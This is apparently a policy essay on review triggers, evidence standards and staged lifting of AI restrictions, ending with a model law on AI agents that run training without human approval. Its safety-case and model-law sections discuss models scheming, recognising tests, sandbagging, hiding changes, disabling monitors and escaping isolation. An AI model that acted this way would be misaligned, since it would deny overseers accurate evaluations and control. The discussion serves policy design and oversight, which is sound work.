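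Staggered expiry dates make it easier for lawmakers to renew one part of a restriction and let another lapse. If every part expires on the same day, they may renew all of it to save the part they care about. In the 2021 Swiss consultation, the Green Liberal party and the canton of St. Gallen wanted to extend the moratorium for older kinds of GM crop but not for gene-edited plants. If the two groups of plants had had separate expiry dates, parliament would have had to decide on gene editing separately. Most state sunset laws staggered their reviews for another reason, to avoid examining every agency in the same year. But staggering gives lobbyists more votes to influence, and it can let one rule expire while another still depends on it. For example, a limit on dangerous experiments is hard to enforce if the duty to report them expired a year earlier.

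An evaluation before the vote is useful, but its timing matters. In Switzerland, most of the lower house had already backed an extension by the time the scientists reported. A stricter clause could forbid lawmakers to introduce a renewal bill until the evaluation has been public for several months, and require the bill's sponsors to state their reasons. If they relied on public opinion instead of safety, as the Swiss government did in 2013, voters would at least know that more safety research was unlikely to change the result.

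Colorado's evaluations were poor value because the boards they closed had spent almost nothing. But the cost of an evaluation is trivial compared with the cost of restricting a whole technology. The Swiss research programme, for example, cost about 1.50 francs per resident.

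## Review triggers and evidence standards for AI restrictions

An expiry date forces lawmakers to decide whether to keep a restriction, but it gives them no basis for deciding. They also need a rule for when to lift the restriction, an agreed way to judge the evidence, and a trigger for an earlier review if the facts change.

### When to lift

Officials should lift a restriction when the technology's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm over the same period. They should wait another year only if what they would learn in that time is worth more than the benefit lost.

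Suppose a government has restricted an AI activity that would be worth 100 a year for ten years if safe (the numbers in this example are invented). If the activity is dangerous but the harm is reversible, officials notice within a year after the restriction is lifted and restore it, and the total damage is 500. If the harm is irreversible, the damage is 50,000. If the activity is dangerous, each year of research has a 50% chance of revealing that.

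Let p be the chance that the activity is dangerous and D the damage it would then do. Lifting now is better than a permanent ban if

(1 − p) × 1,000 > p × D.

Waiting a year loses 100 if the activity is safe. It avoids the damage if the activity is dangerous and the research exposes this. Lifting now is therefore better than another year of research if

(1 − p) × 100 > p × 0.5 × D.

| | Reversible harm | Irreversible harm |
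|---|---|---|
| Lifting beats a permanent ban if p is below | 67% | 2% |
| Lifting now beats another year of research if p is below | 29% | 0.4% |
| Years of research without bad news needed before lifting, if p starts at 10% | 0 | 5 |

When the chance of danger is 10 percent, the government should lift the restriction immediately if it could undo the harm. If it couldn't, it should wait until five years of research have found no evidence of danger, which would lower the chance to about 0.35 percent.

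In this example, the speed of research matters more than the likelihood of disaster, which people who disagree about AI often argue over. Raising the initial chance of danger from 10 to 20 percent only lengthens the wait before lifting the restriction from five years to six. But if each year of research has a one-in-ten chance of exposing the danger, instead of one in two, the chance of danger is still almost 4 percent after ten years without bad news, and lifting the restriction is never worthwhile.

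Nobody has reliable figures for advanced AI to put into these formulas. Officials who try to use the formulas will at least have to state what they expect research to reveal, and by when.

### A yearly review in the EU

The simplest review trigger is a date. The European Commission's *Article 112* reproduces a provision that requires the Commission to consider each year whether to amend two lists in the EU's AI Act. One covers prohibited practices, such as some kinds of manipulation and surveillance. The other covers high-risk uses, which are allowed if companies meet certain requirements.

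The European Commission adopted its first review in May 2026, almost 22 months after the EU AI Act came into force. According to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), most governments saw no need to change the prohibitions, which had applied only since February 2025. The Commission also examined 3,791 reported incidents and received 547 responses to a consultation. It identified one potential gap in the prohibitions, concerning AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

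The Commission can remove a use from the high-risk list only if it shows that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not reduce protection. Its criteria for reviewing the prohibitions mention only harmful practices that existing law fails to cover, so the review can reveal a missing ban but is poorly designed to find one that is no longer needed. The Commission can amend the high-risk list itself, but changing a prohibition takes new legislation.

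This bias is defensible for the current prohibitions. Lawmakers adopted them because they thought the practices violated fundamental rights, and better safety tests would not change that. Most respondents did not ask the Commission to remove any. But a moratorium based on safety needs a review that considers both tightening and loosening it.

### How often to look again

The Commission's review covered incidents up to 31 May 2025, so the newest were almost a year old when it reported. That is a long time in AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

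| Time between reviews | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 4 years | 13.3 | about 10,000 times |

The AI Act requires a general evaluation every four years from 2029, and the American gain-of-function policy requires a review only that often. Nobody knows whether AI will keep progressing at its present pace for four years, but a four-year interval is a poor choice because it would be harmless only if progress slowed. Six months seems reasonable for a restriction on the most capable models. A shorter interval would leave little time for the review itself.

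The doubling time is better established than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder than others. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, going from 3 minutes to 30, a range leading models have now passed, was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

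A model with twice the time horizon is also not twice as dangerous or twice as useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR also found weaknesses on tasks that a computer can't mark. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the resulting designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The doubling time is therefore a good guide to how often officials should review restrictions, but not to what they should decide.

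### Incidents and capability thresholds

A review triggered by an event can happen much sooner than one set for a fixed date. But accidents attract attention and good news usually doesn't, so a year without incidents or a better safeguard gives nobody a pressing reason to start a review. A restriction should therefore list events that require officials to consider loosening it, such as a successful trial of a new monitoring system or results like those of the polyoma experiments.

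Companies' safety policies mostly rely on measurements. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company must also sufficiently reduce those risks during development.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's August 2026 pause both to an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking.

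The measurement prompted OpenAI to act before releasing the model, while a yearly review might have missed the chance. But OpenAI was also rewriting the framework because the company considered it outdated, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). When a company revises a threshold it has just reached, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is adapting the threshold to new technology or loosening its own restrictions. The old threshold should stay in force until someone independent has approved the new one.

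Fixed thresholds need revision, partly because tests stop working. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a model with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours and a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had set a limit of 24 hours, nobody could have said whether that model exceeded it. METR has since added longer tasks, but new models may outgrow those too. Even with a working test, an error by a factor of 2.3 would make a threshold take effect about four months too early or too late at the current pace of progress.

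Thresholds based on computing power also go out of date because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If that amount halves every year, then after four years developers could match a model trained with 10^25 operations by using about 6 × 10^23, and a law with the old threshold would not cover the new model. A threshold can also become too strict, since a hacking skill that threatens hospitals today may be nearly harmless once defenders have fixed the flaws it exploits.

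A relative threshold partly avoids these problems. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as people and their defences improve. However, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify the threshold or how to pass the check.

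### What an evidence standard must settle

Whoever reviews a restriction has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. England's standard for lifting its fracking moratorium failed largely because "compelling new evidence" could mean almost anything. A usable standard specifies who must prove what, which tests count, who judges the results and what happens if they are unclear.

The burden of proof should depend on whether the harm is reversible. In the worked example, it was right to lift the restriction at once when the chance of reversible harm was 10 percent, so a regulator who wanted to keep that restriction should have to justify it. If the harm is irreversible, the developer should have to show that the chance is far below 10 percent.

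The standard should specify the tests but let an independent body replace any that newer models have made obsolete. It should also set the passing result before anyone runs a test. Otherwise a company that narrowly fails can argue that its result is good enough, and an official who dislikes a pass can demand more.

The hardest question is who should judge the evidence. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Outside evaluators are more independent, but companies control what those evaluators may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster, which is a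 real concern. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions had occurred, but readers still have to trust its reading of evidence they can't see.

OpenAI has begun a trial in which four outside organisations, including METR, work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI has also supported a California bill on standards for AI auditors. A company can stop inviting assessors it chose itself, so these arrangements would be more convincing if a regulator chose the assessors and could read everything they read.

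The standard should set a default for when evidence is unclear. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was planning as though each new model could pose a high risk. Assuming the worst is sensible for a short time, particularly when the harm would be irreversible. But if unclear results simply extend a restriction, its supporters have no reason to resolve them. The standard should therefore require the regulator to name the missing test, set a date for it and make sure it is funded.

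### Safety cases

One possible evidence standard is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because AI would be hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants.

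The method's advantage is that critics can find the step where an argument fails. Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument had two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and "situational awareness", an understanding of its own circumstances.
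2. Tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) criticized both steps of DeepMind's argument. Severe harm does not always require stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. The tests were good evidence that Gemini did badly on those tasks but weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use. DeepMind had also not defined "severe harm" or justified how long the case would stay valid, while its engineers were working to improve some of the abilities the case said Gemini lacked.

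DeepMind may have meant the case only as research, and the reviewers praised its clarity. They could find these faults because DeepMind had published the argument. But six people working one day a week took about three months to finish the review, and at the current pace, time horizons nearly double in that time. A regulator who wants quicker answers will have to pay for full-time reviewers and bring them in before training ends.

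A more basic problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, or deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's case did not rule this out for Gemini. Suppose 10 percent of models are dangerous, safe models always pass a test, and the test catches 90 percent of dangerous ones. A model that passes then has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognise the test four times out of five and then behave well, that chance is about 8 percent. Repeating the same test may hardly help, because a model that recognised it once will probably recognise it again.

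Better tests would be so similar to ordinary work that a model couldn't tell the difference. Evidence about barriers is also useful, because barriers that can contain a hostile model don't depend on the model behaving well.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to write safety cases after building a model, to justify releasing it, whereas engineers in other industries begin a case at the design stage and maintain it until they retire the system. Writing the case late can lead to "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision managers have already made. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds that a case can become detached from the understanding that decision-makers need. A regulator could check for this by questioning executives about the weakest part of their argument.

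Despite these faults, a safety case is a better basis for lifting a restriction than a general demand for proof of safety, as long as the regulator sets the claim and the required results in advance. But a safety case only covers the argument for lifting the restriction, so the regulator should also have to publish a case for keeping it, including an estimate of the losses from delay.

### Scope, research, stages and snap-backs

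Four further provisions would reduce the damage when officials get the main decision wrong.

A precise scope, with quick rulings on what it covers, would limit chilling effects like that of the FDA's strep A rule. A regulator should have to answer questions about scope within days and publish the answers, so that others with similar projects can use them.

Restrictions also need an exemption for research that could show whether they are necessary. In the worked example, only research could bring the chance of irreversible harm low enough to justify lifting the restriction. The EU allows something similar in its regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI systems under supervision. The Commission expects the sandboxes to supply evidence for later reviews. Research on a dangerous ability can cause the harm that the restriction is meant to prevent, so the exemption should require isolation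 and limit the scale of the work.

Lifting a restriction in stages produces evidence that laboratory tests can't. A regulator might allow an activity at a few sites, then at more, and then everywhere. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that risk management standards already call for repeated assessment, including after developers add safeguards. Each stage needs a minimum length, so that problems have time to appear. It also needs a deadline for the regulator to decide on the next one, because otherwise the first stage could become permanent.

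A snap-back clause makes it safer to lift a restriction early because officials can reimpose it after a warning sign without winning a new vote. England's traffic light system for fracking worked this way on a small scale. Because one false alarm could otherwise bring back the whole moratorium, the reimposed restriction should end after a short fixed period unless the regulator gives reasons to keep it.

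The clause is useless if nobody can stop the activity. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, anyone can keep a copy. Publishing weights should therefore be the last stage. Stopping many companies at once is also difficult. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said the world lacked the tools to slow the whole field deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

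### A model restriction

These provisions might fit together as follows in a law on AI agents training new AI models without human approval. Such training is a central part of the recursive self-improvement that Representative Casar wants to restrict.

1. **Scope.** A company may not let an AI agent start or change a large training run unless a named employee has approved that step. A run is large if it uses at least a tenth as much computing as the largest run reported to the regulator in the past year. Agents may still write code, propose experiments and analyse results.
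2. **Rulings.** The regulator answers questions about scope within ten working days and publishes the answers without trade secrets.
3. **Research.** Researchers may let agents train models without approval on isolated computers, using up to a thousandth of the computing in a large run, if they report the results.
4. **Evidence.** To gain an exemption, a company submits a safety case. Its monitoring must catch all of 300 harmful changes that outside testers hide among ordinary ones. The testers must also spend three months trying, and failing, to get agents past the company's barriers. The regulator chooses the testers and pays them from a levy on developers.
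5. **Decision.** The regulator decides within 60 days of the tests. If the results are unclear, it must name and fund a further test, to be finished within six months. If it makes no decision, the first stage of the exemption begins.
6. **Stages.** For three months, employees may approve changes in batches. For the next three, agents may work for up to a day without approval. After that they need no approval.
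7. **Snap-back.** If an agent hides a change, disables monitoring or escapes its isolated environment, the company returns to step-by-step approval for 60 days. The regulator may extend this only with published reasons.
8. **Review and expiry.** The regulator reviews the restriction every six months, and within 30 days of a serious incident or a successful safety case. The restriction expires after two years unless the legislature renews it in a separate vote.

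A company with good monitoring could be free of the approval rule in about 11 months. Until then, a two-month training run that needed 20 approvals, each taking two hours, would be delayed by less than two days, or about 3 percent. A ban on training would cause a much longer delay. A hostile government could still block exemptions by never choosing any testers, but the rule expires after two years unless the legislature votes to renew it.

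Ending the restriction too early is the more serious danger. The test is demanding, because a monitor that missed 1 percent of harmful changes would have only about a 5 percent chance of catching all 300. But passing it shows only that the monitor catches the kinds of harmful change the testers thought of, and a capable model might make other kinds.

The snap-back gives some protection even if the monitor is imperfect. Suppose a dangerous model attempts 100 harmful changes and the monitor has a 1 percent chance of missing each one. If nobody acts on the alarms, the chance that at least one change gets through is 63 percent. If the first alarm stops the model, a change gets through only if the monitor misses the first attempt, so the chance is 1 percent. Companies would have an incentive to conceal alarms, so the penalty for concealment must be much worse than 60 days of approvals.

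The expiry clause fails this test. If the legislature is deadlocked after two years, the restriction ends even if no company has shown that its monitoring works. Because the approval rule imposes so little burden, the law should instead default to approval in batches if there is no vote. That weaker rule might outlast its reason, but a company with good monitoring could still earn an exemption.
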